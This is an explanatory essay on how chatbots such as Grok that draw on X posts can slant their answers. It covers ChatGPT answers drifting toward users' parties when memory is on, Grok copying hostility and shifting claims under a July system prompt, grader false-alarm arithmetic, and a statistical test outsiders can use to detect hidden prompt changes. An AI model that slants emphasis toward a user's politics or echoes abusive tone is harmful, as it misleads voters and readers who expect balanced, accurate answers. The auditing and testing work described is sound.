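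A chatbot that declines to recommend a candidate can still slant the rest of its answer. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a preliminary report from the Algorithms+Elections Project at Princeton, covers 160 Americans who asked ChatGPT about the midterms from their own accounts, twice with its memory of earlier conversations on and twice with it off. Only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote contained an outright recommendation. But with memory on, answers moved 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, apparently through what they emphasized, since sources and tone were much the same. The shift is too small to see in a single answer. Reading lopsided posts could plausibly shift a chatbot's emphasis in the same way, even if it never recommends a candidate.

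A narrower refusal is often more useful. If a search finds posts from only one side, the model can describe those posts but decline to say what the public thinks.

### Checking the finished answer

As a last check, a second model can compare the finished answer with the retrieved posts and look for unsupported claims, missing attributions, or hostile language copied from the thread. SpaceXAI uses a grader of this kind to measure how often Grok makes things up, and its Grok 4.6 card gives a rate of 1.7%. Checking an answer against the posts doesn't catch a false claim if a post supports it.

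Such checks also raise many false alarms when real faults are rare. Suppose that 1% of answers misuse a post, and that the checker catches 90% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the others. At 300,000 replies a day, roughly @grok's volume in late 2025, it would flag 17,550 replies, only 2,700 of them faulty, and miss another 300 faulty ones. People can't review that many, so the system has to handle most of them automatically. Having the model rewrite a flagged answer does less harm than blocking it, particularly if the checker flags one side's way of talking more often.

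The models that judge chatbots' answers may well be politically biased too. The Princeton researchers used judging models from Anthropic and OpenAI, and hid from both whether an answer was personalized. Vetto, a company that scored models' neutrality over long conversations with a panel of four judging models, warns that human and AI judges may both carry political biases. Its panel ranked Grok 4.3 first, with a pass rate of 72%. This seems to conflict with Convovo's finding that Grok 4.7 overwhelmingly picked Republicans, but Vetto tested whether models stay neutral under pressure from a user, while Convovo required them to name someone.

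Outsiders can use finished answers to detect that a developer has changed the prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, adapted a statistical test for this purpose:

1. Ask a fixed set of questions several times, and repeat the whole set later.
2. Convert each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, average each batch, and measure how similar the two averages are.
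3. Shuffle the answers to each question between the batches, and measure again. Repeat this many times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the shuffled batches are as dissimilar as the real ones, report a change.

In 50 comparisons based on Grok 4's real system prompt, the test flagged all 37 where the prompt had changed and none of the 13 where it hadn't. It detects a change, but not its direction or whether it is for the worse. It also relies on nothing else having changed, so if the chatbot has live search, changes in the news would set it off too. An auditor can avoid this by replaying saved posts or turning search off.

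A daily test would have had about a two in three chance of falling within the 16 hours that the July instructions were live, and a test every 12 hours would certainly have done so. But more frequent testing also produces more false alarms. At the 5% threshold, a daily test on a single topic would produce about 18 a year, so it is sensible to repeat any test that comes back positive before announcing the result.

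### Different rules for different questions

One instruction can't suit every question, because posts deserve different amounts of influence in different cases.

Tone is the easiest case. A bot has little reason to copy the hostility of the people it replies to, and xAI's repair suggests that removing a few lines can make a large difference. The developer can tell the model to take the subject from the thread but not the tone, then ask the same question in a polite thread and an abusive one to check that the replies are about equally civil. Because users choose the threads, the developer should test the worst ones it can find as well as typical ones.

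For settled facts, such as a voting deadline, $\beta$ should be close to zero, and any influence from who posts on X is a fault. The model should look for an official source and check posts against it. In August 2024, five US secretaries of state complained that Grok was giving false ballot deadlines, and xAI responded by adding a link at the top of answers about elections, according to the Columbia Journalism Review. A fixed link works even when the model's answer is wrong, provided people click on it.

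Current models are good at resisting a single wrong claim. SpaceXAI reports that Grok 4.6 gave up a correct answer in only 0.04% of tests where the user supplied misleading context. A developer should also run a harder test, in which the model retrieves forty posts that all repeat the same false deadline.

The answers to some seemingly factual questions depend on the choice of measure. In June 2025, Grok's answer was that right-wing violence in the United States tended to be deadlier, which several studies support. With the July prompt, its answer was that the left was associated with more incidents. Deaths and incidents are different measures, so the developer should require the model to name the measure it uses on such questions and give the main alternatives.

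Instructions help least with contested opinions. The model can attribute views, explain the arguments on each side and avoid picking a winner, but it can't learn from an instruction what absent users would have written. If a user wants to know what people on X are saying, the answer should change when the people on X change. If the user wants to know what the public thinks, the model should look for a poll and, if it finds none, say that it has only posts. The two questions need separate instructions because users often ask what people are saying on X when they mean to ask what the public thinks.

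Breaking events are the hardest case, since for the first hour the only evidence may be a few posts from people nearby. The model can report what these witnesses have posted, along with when they posted it and where they appear to be, and say that nobody has confirmed it. Refusing to answer would withhold useful warnings about a fire or a shooting, and waiting for an official source could take too long. The model should also give the time of its own answer, because a public reply stays in the thread after the facts have changed.

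A developer can test these instructions on saved posts from the first hour of past events whose outcomes are now known. The score should count both the false claims the model stated as fact and the true warnings it left out, because a model can reduce either number to zero by letting the other rise.
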